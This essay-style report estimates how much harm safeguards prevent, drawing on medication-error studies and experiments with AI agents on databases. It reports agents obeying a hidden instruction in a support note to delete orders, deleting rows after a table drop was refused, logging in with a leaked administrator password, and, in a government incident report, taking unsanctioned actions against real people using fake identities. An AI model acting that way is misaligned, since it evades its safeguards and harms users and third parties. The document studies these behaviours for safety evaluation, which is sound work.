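The 7.5% rate is much harder to dismiss. It comes from errors that clinicians had already judged able to cause serious or life-threatening harm, about a tenth of all the errors that the observers saw. For the panel to be right about its 300, the intercepted errors must be four times as dangerous as those. (Only ten injuries lie behind the 7.5%, so the factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 7.)

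The errors caught in Cork don't look unusually dangerous. Gallagher and colleagues judged that 80% of the interventions prevented a potential ADE, whereas the Sydney pharmacists gave that label to 27% of the prescribing errors they found. A broader group should contain more mild errors and have a lower harm rate. Yet the 2,734 interventions to which Gallagher and colleagues assigned a harm probability of at least 10% average 24%, well above the 7.5% to 16% that researchers observed for dangerous errors that took effect.

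### Why a panel could still be right

Safeguards may catch the most dangerous errors because those are the easiest to notice. A pharmacist is more likely to stop a tenfold overdose than a dose that is 20% too high. Some invented numbers show how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose that glaring errors harm half of patients and ordinary ones harm 5%. A harm rate of 7.5% among escaped errors then requires about 6% of them to be glaring, and a rate of 30% among intercepted errors requires about 56%. If as many errors escape as staff intercept, staff must catch 91% of the glaring errors and 32% of the ordinary ones.

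That could be true, so a factor of four doesn't by itself show that a panel is wrong. But a panel that relies on this argument should be able to point to the glaring errors. In Cork, only 119 interventions, fewer than 3%, got the highest probability.

A wrong prescription can also do more damage than a single wrong dose, because it may be repeated for days. Most of the bedside errors behind the 7.5% were mistakes with one dose, so the 10.9% from the Sydney prescriptions is a fairer comparison in this respect. It brings the factor down from 4 to 2.8. But many dangerous orders lapse before anyone gives the drug. The judges in the Malaysian study were told to assume that each error reached the patient. If a panel assumes the same about a pharmacist's interventions, its probabilities have to be multiplied by the chance that the order would have taken effect.

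Follow-up misses some injuries too, as the Sydney researchers acknowledge. Suppose that intercepted errors are $s$ times as dangerous as escaped ones and that reviewers find a fraction $d$ of the injuries from escaped errors. The true harm rate for intercepted errors is then

$$\text{observed harm rate} \times \frac{s}{d}.$$

If caught errors are twice as likely to be harmful as uncaught ones ($s = 2$) and reviewers find half of the injuries ($d = 0.5$), an observed 7.5% becomes 30%, as the panel expected. Neither assumption is unreasonable. In Amsterdam, the share of uncaught errors that caused harm halved after the pharmacist arrived, though chance could explain the fall. Missed injuries are harder to quantify. If a quarter of the Sydney panels' doubtful cases involved harm, those panels found about 70% of the injuries.

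The panel could also be using a wider definition of harm. Gallagher and colleagues define an adverse drug event as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who takes a medicine, even if the medicine didn't cause it. Under that definition, 40% might be reasonable for a sick patient. But the follow-up studies count only injuries that reviewers linked to the error, and catching an error can prevent only the harm that the error would have caused.

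The Boston harm rates (39% overall and 61% for ordering errors) would support the panel. These rates are probably too high because the investigators missed some harmless errors, but they may not have missed many.

For some decisions, the exact harm rate doesn't matter much. The interventions in Cork cost about €82,000 in pharmacists' time, so they paid for themselves if they prevented 78 injuries, or 2.3% of the 3,417 potential ADEs. They would have prevented 256 injuries at a harm rate of 7.5% and 116 at 3.4%, but only 34 at 1%, which would have lost money. The true break-even point is higher, because Gallagher and colleagues left out the time pharmacists spent looking for problems. They also counted every intervention as if the doctor had accepted it, although they had a record of acceptance for only 30%.

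## Agent errors that were allowed to run

Researchers can safely study uncaught errors by giving an AI agent a database of invented customers and letting every mistake run, whereas they can't give a child ten times the right dose of morphine. Kaya and colleagues used this method in a preregistered study of November 2026, fixing their hypotheses and main measures before the main run. They added some of their most useful analyses after seeing the first results.

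### Scripted mistakes

In the first part of the study, which involved no AI, Kaya and colleagues wrote 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting every row, or running a cleanup meant for test data against the live data. A script made each mistake on four common databases and then tried to recover the data, once with only the database's default recovery features and once with the minimum backup that the vendor's documentation describes.

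| Database | Applicable mistakes that caused permanent loss, no backup | The same, with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 15 of 17 (88%) | none |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 (86%) | none |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 (86%) | none |
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 (81%) | none |

Without a backup, 68 of the 80 combinations (85%) permanently destroyed data, but none did when there was a backup. An expert who sees only the command can't tell whether a backup exists.

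Neither percentage measures how often agents' mistakes cause harm in practice. The researchers picked mistakes that destroy things, which explains the 85%. The zero comes from backups made just after the data was loaded, with no other changes before the mistake. On a working system, restoring last night's copy of an SQLite file would lose everything customers had added since. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data also left in place an administrator account that the script had created by mistake.

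One mistake had different results on different databases. The script opened a transaction (a group of changes that can be cancelled together), dropped the orders table and then cancelled the transaction. On PostgreSQL and SQLite, cancelling restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB make all pending changes permanent as soon as a table is dropped, so the orders were lost.

### Live agents on nine databases

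In the second part, AI models chose the commands. The main results come from four small open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, all running on one laptop. Each model attempted 12 tasks on each of nine databases, with three wordings per task and three runs per wording. Across the four models, that makes 432 trials per database.

Four of the tasks were routine, such as marking an order as shipped. The other eight contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. In one, the agent had to free up disk space quickly. In another, it had to summarise some support notes, one of which contained an instruction for AI assistants to delete all cancelled orders first. To measure damage, the researchers marked one record in fifty as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if a protected record disappeared or changed in a way the task didn't require, and the database's own recovery features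 couldn't restore it. None of these trials had an added backup.

With default settings, the agents issued at least one destructive command in 36% of trials on Valkey and 62% on SQLite, with the other databases in between.

| Database | Trials with a destructive command | Trials with loss before recovery | Trials with loss after recovery | Harm rate given a destructive command | Trials that lost original records |
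|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 246 | 62 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 260 | 68 | 17 | 7% | 17 |
| MongoDB | 177 | 30 | 30 | 17% | 5 |
| OpenSearch | 212 | 47 | 47 | 20% | 14 |
| PostgreSQL | 253 | 59 | 59 | 23% | 21 |
| Kafka | 202 | 49 | 49 | 23% | 14 |
| SQLite | 268 | 67 | 67 | 25% | 27 |
| MySQL | 262 | 66 | 66 | 25% | 31 |
| Valkey | 155 | 57 | 57 | 35% | 48 |
| All | 2,035 | 505 | 392 | 19% | 177 |

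(The harm rate leaves out nine losses in trials where the scoring program didn't recognise any command as destructive, and one ClickHouse trial that the researchers excluded. The pooled 19% is therefore 383 of 2,034.)

### Nine, thirteen, nineteen or twenty-nine per cent

As with the hospital figures, the 19% depends on what is included in the denominator. The scoring program counted any command that deletes or updates data as destructive, even if the user had asked for it. It flagged 90% of trials in a task that asked the agent to delete certain records, 72% in one that asked it to update a record, and 70% in one that asked it to raise some prices. Most of these flagged actions were correct, so they lower the harm rate, as false alarms do among overridden drug alerts. Without those three tasks, the rate is about 29%.

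The definition of loss, by contrast, raises the rate. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table, and the original survived. In 154 of these, the user had told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the copy wasn't on it, so the agent did what it was told. The other 61 came from the disk-space task. Losing a spare copy matters if the original fails later, but nothing irreplaceable disappeared in these trials. Counting only original records lowers the rate from 19% to at most 9%.

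With both changes, the rate is about 13%. This is probably the fairest of the four figures for an agent working without a backup. It still counts some correct deletions, because other tasks asked the agent to clear out test data.

The figures are also less precise than 2,034 trials would suggest, because each database had only 36 differently worded tasks and repeated runs of the same task by the same model nearly always ended the same way. For MySQL, 15% of all trials ended in permanent loss. Treating every trial as independent gives an interval of 12% to 19%, while resampling whole tasks gives 7% to 25%.

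Kaya and colleagues tested no frontier models, so the rates may not apply to the agents that companies use. Better models might make fewer mistakes, but the study gives little evidence that their mistakes would be milder. A model with 35 billion parameters was much better at routine tasks on some databases than a smaller model from the same family, but it caused permanent loss in 12.7% of its trials, compared with 10.8% for the smaller one. That comparison uses only one run per wording. Agents that are bad at routine tasks can also do serious damage, because wiping a database takes one short command and no knowledge of what is in it. On Kafka, the four main models completed only 8% of routine tasks but lost protected data in 17% of hazardous ones. On Valkey, they completed 26% of routine tasks and lost protected data in 19% of hazardous ones.

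The researchers develop a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and sell a related product. They disclose this, and the test did not include their own agent. A bigger weakness is that they report no human check of the scoring program, because they planned one but didn't document it well enough to use.

### The same damage, with and without an undo

On five of the databases (Cassandra, ClickHouse, PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL), the agents did about the same amount of initial damage. Roughly a quarter of the trials with a destructive command lost protected records before recovery. After recovery, the share ranged from 0% on Cassandra to 25% on MySQL and SQLite. The harm rate is a product of two shares:

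$$\text{harm rate} = \text{share that destroy something} \times \text{share of those that nobody can undo}.$$

For PostgreSQL this is about 23% × 100%, for ClickHouse 26% × 25%, and for Cassandra 25% × 0%. The first share depends mostly on the agents' behaviour, and the second on how the system was set up before the agents started.

Cassandra does well because, by default, it saves a copy of a table before anyone empties or drops it. It doesn't do this before changes to individual rows, so a different mix of mistakes would have caused permanent loss in Cassandra too. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. Kaya and colleagues tried to restore the tables within seconds, so the 7% is for mistakes that somebody notices almost immediately. In practice people may not notice that quickly, particularly if the agent doesn't tell them. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent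 left no usable account of what it had done, usually because it ran out of turns before writing its report.

Valkey's 35% partly reflects how the researchers arranged the data. Valkey numbers its databases, and every connection starts in number 0, where the researchers put the live data. In 23 of the 57 trials with loss, an agent that was supposed to empty the test database ran the command to empty the current database without switching first. If the test data had been in number 0, the same command would have been correct.

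MySQL might have done better on a real server. By default it keeps a log of changes that can help rebuild lost data, but the researchers loaded the data with logging turned off and cleared the log before each trial.

The share of trials with permanent loss also varied by model, from 3% to 17% across the four main models, which is about as wide as the range between databases. A harm rate for "agents that drop tables" is therefore of little use without details of the agent, the database, its settings, its backups and how quickly someone would notice.

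### What refusing a command prevented

Kaya and colleagues also repeated the trials on eight of the databases with the agent's account restricted, so that the database refused many destructive commands. The models, tasks and wordings were the same. The difference between the two sets of trials directly measures averted harm without a panel.

With restrictions in place on PostgreSQL, the database refused at least one command in 115 of 432 trials, and the number of trials with permanent loss fell from 59 to 22. The restrictions therefore prevented about one loss for every three trials with a refusal. But they protected only the spare copy of the orders. Original records disappeared in 21 trials whether or not the restrictions were in place.

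About half of those losses came from the support note with the hidden instruction. Agents that followed the instruction deleted orders row by row, which the restricted account still allowed. In the disk-space task, when the database blocked agents from dropping or emptying a table, some deleted rows from it instead. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

An expert who saw only the refused command would probably credit the refusal with saving the whole table. The usual estimate of averted harm makes the same assumption, because it treats the blocked action as the end of the story. A better calculation is

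$$\text{averted harm} = \text{harm if the action had run} - \text{harm from what the agent does instead}.$$

Something similar can happen in a hospital, where a doctor who cancels one drug often prescribes another. The problem may be worse with agents because they try alternatives within seconds.

Some alternatives were more worrying than the original command. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agent read it in 106 of 4,032 restricted trials and logged in with it in 24 of those, nearly always after a refusal. In most of the 24, the agent used the password to make a change that the user had requested but the agent's own account couldn't make. In two, it used the password to delete data permanently.

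Blocking worked much better on Valkey. Original records disappeared in 48 trials without restrictions and in none with them, because nearly all the losses came from commands that wipe a whole database, which the restricted account couldn't run.

### Running a blocked action on a copy

Kaya and colleagues didn't test whether ClickHouse and Cassandra could recover the lost data when they first ran the live trials, so they later replayed the 194 trials in which these databases lost data. For each one, they reset the database to its original state, reran the agent's successful commands in the same order and from the same account, and compared the result with the original record before attempting recovery. The changes matched in 193 trials. In the other, the agent had set old orders to expire, and the replay lost 65 protected records instead of 64.

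A company could use the same method on an action that a safeguard has blocked:

1. Copy the files or database as they were when the safeguard stopped the action, including the agent's permissions.
2. Disconnect the copy from the internet and from every live system.
3. Run the blocked command on the copy.
4. Compare the copy before and after, without relying on the agent's description.
5. Try to restore the lost data, using only the backups that existed at the time.

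The company can find out what a blocked command to delete a folder would have done by running it in a test, whereas no one can find out what 10 mg would have done to the first child in the morphine example. The company can also repeat the test with an older backup, or wait an hour before starting the recovery, to see how much the outcome depends on the backup's age and the delay.

The 193 matches are encouraging, but they come from small databases that nobody else was using. On a busy system, a replay could differ from the real outcome because other people made changes or because the command depends on the time of day. Kaya and colleagues could also compare each replay with a real outcome, which a blocked action doesn't have. A company could test its copying method on commands that did run, and trust it for blocked ones only if those replays match the real outcomes.

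Replaying a single command may also not be enough, because the harm can depend on what the agent does next. After deleting the wrong folder, an agent might notice and restore it, or it might delete the backup too. The company could let the agent continue on the copy, but a language model may act differently each time, so estimating how often each outcome occurs would take several runs. In the database study, all three runs had the same result, either permanent loss or none, for about 95% of tasks. But most tasks ended without a loss, so their results would often match anyway.

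Even a perfect copy of the system leaves out the people around it. It can show that a dropped table is recoverable for eight minutes, but not whether anyone would have noticed in that time. It may also lack a backup that the company doesn't know about, like the one that saved DataTalks.Club's data.

### Messages, payments and other people's systems

Replay is much less useful when an action affects something outside the copy. If a safeguard stops an agent from emailing a customer list to a stranger, a replay can confirm the address and the attachment, but it can't show whether the stranger would have deleted the email or sold the list. If the agent tries to pay the wrong account, the outcome depends on the bank and the account's owner. A command sent to another company's system could do anything that system allows, and the customer can't copy that system.

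One workaround is to simulate the outside world. In ToolEmu, an early example, a language model plays the part of the agent's tools, so no real email or payment goes out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified held up as real-world risks. This is not a harm rate, because even those failures were only things that could happen. The agents tested are also long out of date. The same survey concludes that the realism of a test environment affects how safe agents appear. In its own runs of 12 models on four safety tests, it found no evidence that the tests ranked the models alike.

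*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

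AISI followed up each of the 19 actions and found no resulting real-world harm, although some had limited effects. The actions were not independent, so a count of 0 in 19 overstates the evidence that the harm rate is low. Counting the ten runs instead gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 28% for the harm rate, which is still too narrow because most of the activity came from a single agent pursuing one plan. AISI could also have missed some harm.

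The agents failed largely because other people were careful. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who became suspicious of a file opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding. If a safeguard had blocked these 19 actions, an expert estimating the harm prevented would have had to guess how careful strangers would be, and no replay could have shown that. The count of zero is also a poor guide to what the same actions would lead to with a less careful maintainer.

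### How often agents do something irreversible

Developers can see far more agent activity than any experiment produces. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from customers who build products on its Claude models. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

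That is about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, but the figure doesn't show how many did harm. Anthropic didn't identify which actions were mistakes or track their outcomes. Most emails to customers, for example, are presumably fine. Anthropic also couldn't separate real actions from tests, and it believes that many of the riskiest-looking ones were security evaluations.

Claude classified the calls based on the instructions and conversation around each one, which is a weak basis for judging whether an action can be undone. A command to drop a table looks much the same on Cassandra, which keeps a copy, as on PostgreSQL, which doesn't, and the conversation may not mention backups. Some of the 99.2% could therefore have been permanent.

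The 0.8% would be especially misleading for blocked actions, because the share of them that are irreversible is probably much higher. Safeguards tend to stop deletions, payments and messages, while most tool calls do routine work. About half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering.

The study found that half of all turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, last less than about 45 seconds. A turn is a stretch in which the agent works without stopping. A user who checks the result straight away would easily catch a dropped table within the eight minutes ClickHouse allows for restoring it. But by early 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. If the agent drops a table near the start of such a turn and the user looks only at the end, it is too late to restore it.

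## Using harm rates to correct judgments of blocked agent actions

Suppose a company's safeguards blocked 1,000 agent actions last year, and an expert panel estimates that 180 of them, or 18%, would have done harm. The company also followed up on its agents' mistaken actions that weren't blocked and found that only 1% did harm. The blocked actions may have been more dangerous than the ones that ran, so the 1% rate alone doesn't show that the panel's estimate is too high.

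To compare them properly, the company has to sort both groups by kind. A kind combines what the action was with where it would have run, such as deleting a database table on a server with hourly backups. Let $b_k$ be the share of blocked actions that belong to kind $k$, and $e_k$ the share of executed errors. Let $h_k$ be the harm rate for executed errors of that kind, and $h_k^*$ the unknown probability that a blocked action of that kind would have done harm. Then

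$$\text{rate wanted} = \sum_k b_k h_k^*, \qquad \text{rate observed} = \sum_k e_k h_k.$$

Except by coincidence, these match only if both groups contain the same mix of kinds ($b_k = e_k$) and blocked actions are as dangerous as executed errors of the same kind ($h_k^* = h_k$). A company can correct for a different mix by weighting each $h_k$ by $b_k$ instead of $e_k$, but it can't correct for a difference in danger within a kind because it can't determine $h_k^*$ from its data.

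The number of blocked actions also needs correcting, since many of them would have changed nothing. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a safeguard that checks an agent's tool calls against a formal policy. In tests on a customer-service benchmark, two versions of the safeguard stopped a total of 1,702 calls. Without it, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. If each version covered as many test runs as the unguarded agents did, the safeguard stopped up to 26 calls for every forbidden call that would have taken effect. Some of the difference probably comes from agents retrying after a refusal, and other blocked calls would have failed anyway. Multiplying all 1,702 by a harm rate for mistakes that took effect would therefore greatly overstate the harm prevented.

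### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

Bail decisions raise the same selective-labels problem as overridden drug alerts. In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial. If the judge releases the defendant, anyone can later check whether they returned to court, but a defendant in jail has no chance to miss the hearing. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains that the people with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the same obstacle arises for AI systems in general because the data come from the decisions that the new system is meant to improve.

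Judges also see things that never enter the records, such as how a defendant behaves in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information leads to inaccurate predictions, because the information can affect both the decision and the outcome. A reviewer of an agent's commands might block a deletion because a colleague has just mentioned that last night's backup failed. That deletion looks the same in the log as the ones the reviewer approved, but it is much more dangerous.

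*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which known outcomes can stand in for the missing ones:

- *Missing at random*: among cases with the same recorded features, the decision to let one through has nothing to do with how it would have turned out.
- *Overlap*: every kind of case has a real chance of being let through.

Human reviewers and automatic safeguards tend to violate different conditions. A reviewer may act on information that isn't in the log, so outcomes are not missing at random. A filter that matches the text of a command uses only information in the log, but it blocks every command that matches, so there may be no overlap between the blocked commands and those allowed to run.

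*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives a similar example from bail, where some defendants may not be eligible for release. One remedy is to assume that cases experts consistently reject would have ended badly. For blocked actions, this would mean assuming they were dangerous, which is what the company wants to test. Logs from before the company installed the filter, or from machines without it, would be better evidence. So would replaying a random sample of blocked commands on a copy of the system, as long as their effects stay inside the copy.

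Private information may matter less than it seems, because people can use it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. If people who approve agent commands use private information no better, the commands they refuse may be only slightly more dangerous than the ones they approve. But a judge can have useful information and still decide badly, so the finding doesn't show that refused and approved commands are similarly dangerous.

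### Strict and lenient reviewers

Some judges release many more defendants than others. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this variation in a method called *contraction*, which avoids having to guess what jailed defendants would have done. Researchers start with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. They use an algorithm to "detain" the riskiest of them until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare the share of the remaining defendants who failed to return to court with the share among those the stricter judge released.

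*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the choice of decision-maker as an *instrument*, which here means something that affects whether a case goes ahead but not how dangerous it is. A company could apply this to agents by sending flagged actions to reviewers at random. Here are some invented results for every 100 flagged actions:

| | Actions approved | Harms | Harm rate |
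|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 80 | 2.4 | 3% |
| Strict reviewer | 60 | 0.6 | 1% |
| Difference | 20 | 1.8 | 9% |

If the lenient reviewer approves everything the strict one would, the 20 extra approvals caused 1.8 extra harms, so actions that only the strict reviewer blocks do harm 9% of the time. Applying the strict reviewer's harm rate of 1% to these actions would have underestimated the averted harm by a factor of nine.

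This comparison gives no information about the 20 actions that both reviewers block, which could all be harmless or all be harmful. The strict reviewer's 40 blocked actions would therefore have caused between 1.8 and 21.8 harms (4.5% to 55%). Kumar and colleagues calculated a range in the same way to account for registry records in which the agent's role was debatable. The share of agent-caused incidents with realized harm ranged from 27% to 42%, depending on how they classified those records.

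### Correcting for severity

The company with 1,000 blocked actions can start by sorting them into severity groups. Its reviewers have to apply the same rules to executed errors, without knowing how those turned out. Otherwise they will tend to call a deletion severe because it caused harm, which would inflate the harm rate for severe errors.

Suppose 90% of the company's executed errors were minor, 9.5% moderate and 0.5% severe, with harm rates of 0.5%, 5% and 20%. These invented figures give the overall rate of about 1%. The blocked actions include far more moderate and severe cases:

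| Severity | Blocked actions | Harm rate, executed errors | Expected harms | Panel's probability | Panel's expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 700 | 0.5% | 3.5 | 5% | 35 |
| Moderate | 250 | 5% | 12.5 | 40% | 100 |
| Severe | 50 | 20% | 10 | 90% | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 2.6% | 26 | 18% | 180 |

Correcting for severity makes a large difference, since applying the overall 1% rate would have given only 10 harms. Even after the correction, the panel's estimate is about seven times too high. The moderate group accounts for more than half of the gap, so the company should start by asking the panel what it expects to go wrong in those cases.

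The panel might answer that the blocked actions were more dangerous than executed errors of the same severity, in ways that the records don't show. The next table tests how large that hidden difference would have to be:

| Danger of blocked actions, compared with executed errors | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | 26 |
| Twice as high | 1% | 10% | 40% | 52 |
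| Four times as high | 2% | 20% | 80% | 104 |
| Eight times as high, up to 100% | 4% | 40% | 100% | 178 |
| The same, except that every severe action does harm | 0.5% | 5% | 100% | 66 |

The panel needs a factor of about eight. Being right about the severe actions isn't enough, since there are only 50 of them.

Whether a factor of eight is plausible depends on what could cause it. Suppose moderate deletions do harm half the time if there is no backup, and never if there is one. A harm rate of 5% then means that one in ten executed deletions had no backup. The panel's 40% would be right only if eight in ten *blocked* deletions had none. A filter that reads only the command can't detect whether a machine has a backup, so the difference would need another cause, such as the company using the filter mainly on old servers that nobody backs up.

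Blocked actions could also be less dangerous than executed errors, because careful teams may be more likely to have both safeguards and backups. The company can find out by recording whether each machine had a backup, then comparing blocked actions with executed errors on machines with the same backup status.

The executed errors may also have done more harm than anyone noticed. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (2026) compares ways of finding harm after an agent has run. In two test environments, a language model that read only the record of what the agent did and said found 53% of confirmed harms. Adding the verdicts of a model that inspected the resulting state of the system raised this to 94%. In another environment, it raised the share only from 67% to 77%. If the company relied on its agents' records and missed 47% of the harm, the estimate of 26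 should be 49. For the panel to be right, blocked actions would then have to be a little over four times as dangerous as executed errors, which is still a large difference but a more plausible one.

### No harm in forty errors

The harm rates in the example may be imprecise, because a company may have very few severe errors from which to estimate them. If the 20% came from 2 harms in 10 errors, the Wilson interval is 6% to 51%, and the 50 severe actions could account for about 3 to 25 harms.

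A record with no harm at all can be especially misleading. Suppose 40 severe errors ran and none did harm. If the true harm rate is $h$, the chance of this happening is $(1-h)^{40}$, assuming the errors are independent. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is

$$h = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%.$$

The company therefore can't rule out a harm rate as high as about 7%, or 3 to 4 harms among its 50 blocked severe actions. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of errors. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 errors without harm, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

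Repeats of the same mistake add much less information. If the 40 errors came from four tasks repeated ten times each, and repeats always had the same outcome, as they nearly always did in the database experiments, there would be only four independent results. The limit would then be 53%, so the clean record would show very little.

### Hiding known outcomes in the panel's queue

So far, the harm rates have replaced the panel's judgment. The panel may still know something useful about each case, such as which of two moderate deletions looks worse. Seed cases let the company keep that knowledge while correcting the probabilities:

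1. Find executed errors by a method that doesn't depend on their outcomes, such as auditing every mistaken command in a random sample of agent runs.
2. Cut each record off just before the command ran, so that it contains the same information as the record of a blocked action.
3. Mix these seed cases with the blocked actions, and don't tell the panel which are which.
4. Ask for the probability of a precisely defined harm, such as losing data that nobody can restore within a week.
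5. Group the seed cases by the panel's probability and count how many in each group did harm.

If the panel gives 100 seed cases a 40% chance of harm and only 5 of them did harm, its 40% really means something like 5%. To correct other probabilities as well, the company can fit a curve. A common choice works with the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{corrected}}}{1-p_{\text{corrected}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{stated}}}{1-p_{\text{stated}}}.$$

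The number $a$ shifts all the probabilities up or down. The number $b$ changes how far apart they are, and a value below 1 means the panel exaggerates the differences between cases. If $a=0$ and $b=1$, the panel needs no correction.

In the severity example, suppose the panel also gives executed errors probabilities of 5%, 40% and 90%, and the true rates are 0.5%, 5% and 20%. A curve with $a=-2.9$ and $b=0.8$ fits these fairly well. It lowers the panel's probabilities to about 0.5%, 4% and 24%. This reduces the panel's total from 180 harms to about 25. The curve can also correct other probabilities, such as 15% or 60%, as long as the seed cases cover that range. The company should test the curve on seed cases that it didn't use for fitting.

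Subtracting the panel's average error from every score may not work. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities of language models, compares an AI judge with three experts in chemical and biological safety. The judge ranked 50 harmful responses in roughly the same order as the experts did (a rank correlation of 0.63), but its scores were 18 points higher on average. The gap was smallest for the responses the experts considered most harmful, so subtracting 18 points from every score would have made the judge's scores for those responses lower than the experts'. The experts' scores were also opinions, so this comparison can't show whether the judge or the experts came closer to the harm the responses would have caused.

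Even a well-fitted curve still assumes that a blocked action with a stated probability of 40% is as dangerous as an executed error with the same rating. This is better than treating all moderate actions alike if the panel's rating already reflects what triggered the safeguard. The assumption fails if the safeguard responded to something the panel never saw.

### Giving some experts more weight

Some panel members may be better calibrated than others, but a simple average weights them all equally. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their answers to seed questions.

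His method needs questions with numerical answers, so "Did this deletion do harm?" won't do. A suitable question is "Of the last 50 table deletions that ran on test servers, how many lost data for good?" For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. If $s_i$ is the share of answers that actually fell in range $i$, $p_i$ the share that should have, and $N$ the number of questions, the calibration score is

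$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right).$$

The score is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. Suppose one expert answers ten questions, and the true values fall in the four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. That expert scores 0.83. Another expert overestimates harm, so the true values fall in the same ranges 5, 4, 1 and 0 times, and the score is 0.0003.

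Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by always answering "between 0 and 50". Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight, which would almost certainly exclude the expert who overestimated harm.

Weighting helps only if at least one expert on the panel is well calibrated. If all the experts believe that deleted data is usually gone forever, even the best of them will overestimate the harm, so the company also needs the fitted curve. An expert can also score well on ten questions by luck, so the company should check that the weighted panel beats a simple average on new seed questions.

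### When the seed cases contain too much harm

If only 2% of executed errors do harm, 200 randomly chosen seed cases will contain about four harmful ones, which is too few to fit a curve. A company could add more harmful cases from its incident reports, but it would then need to adjust the probabilities because the seed cases would no longer represent ordinary errors.

Suppose 30% of the seed cases did harm, and the panel is well calibrated on them, so that 40% of the cases it rates at 40% did harm. The odds of harm were 30 to 70, or 0.43, before anyone looked at a case. They are 40 to 60, or 0.67, for a case rated at 40%. The rating therefore multiplies the odds by 1.56. Among ordinary errors, the odds start at 2 to 98, or 0.020, and the same rating raises them to only 0.032. This is a probability of about 3%. In general, if $\pi_s$ is the share of harmful cases in the seed set and $\pi_r$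 the share in reality, then

$$\frac{p_r}{1-p_r} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_s} \times \frac{\pi_r/(1-\pi_r)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}.$$

A panel that is perfectly calibrated on the seed cases could therefore overestimate harm by a factor of 13 when it judges ordinary actions. The adjustment depends heavily on $\pi_r$. If 5% of ordinary errors do harm instead of 2%, the same rating corresponds to an 8% chance of harm. Correcting the panel's ratings therefore still requires an estimate of $\pi_r$ from a representative sample of executed errors. The harmful seed cases must also resemble ordinary harmful errors. Incident reports favour dramatic errors, which are easier to recognise, so a panel may do better on them than it would in practice.

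### Corrections that researchers already use

Studies of AI agents from 2026 use parts of this procedure, though the ones described here mainly correct the verdicts of language models acting as judges. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining these parts. It tested 30 models on unethical workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process. A language model then judged whether each response with a substantive tool call had carried out the harm.

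One of the researchers labelled 83 of these responses without knowing which model had produced them. The sample deliberately overrepresented rare verdicts, so its raw percentages didn't represent all 16,822 responses. Bonás and colleagues therefore calculated how often the researcher found harm for each of the judge's verdicts, and weighted the results by how common each verdict was overall. This lowered the estimated share of harmful responses from the judge's 94.8% to 82.5%, with an interval of 69% to 93%. The interval is wide because a few disagreements about common verdicts have a large effect. The human labels are also only one person's opinions of responses in one language.

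When the tool calls were replayed on a simulated organisation, 26% of the responses that the judge had labelled as openly complying with the harmful request changed nothing. In another response, which the judge had labelled ambiguous, an agent reported excluding 54 job candidates, but its filter matched nobody in the replay. An expert who read only the command and the report could easily credit a safeguard with preventing discrimination that would not have happened, at least in that database.

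The remaining 74% isn't a harm rate, because the simulation counted any change, including an ordinary message. Of the responses the judge had classed as redirecting the request instead of carrying out the harm, 98% changed something. A company that uses replays as seed cases therefore has to decide which changes count as harm.

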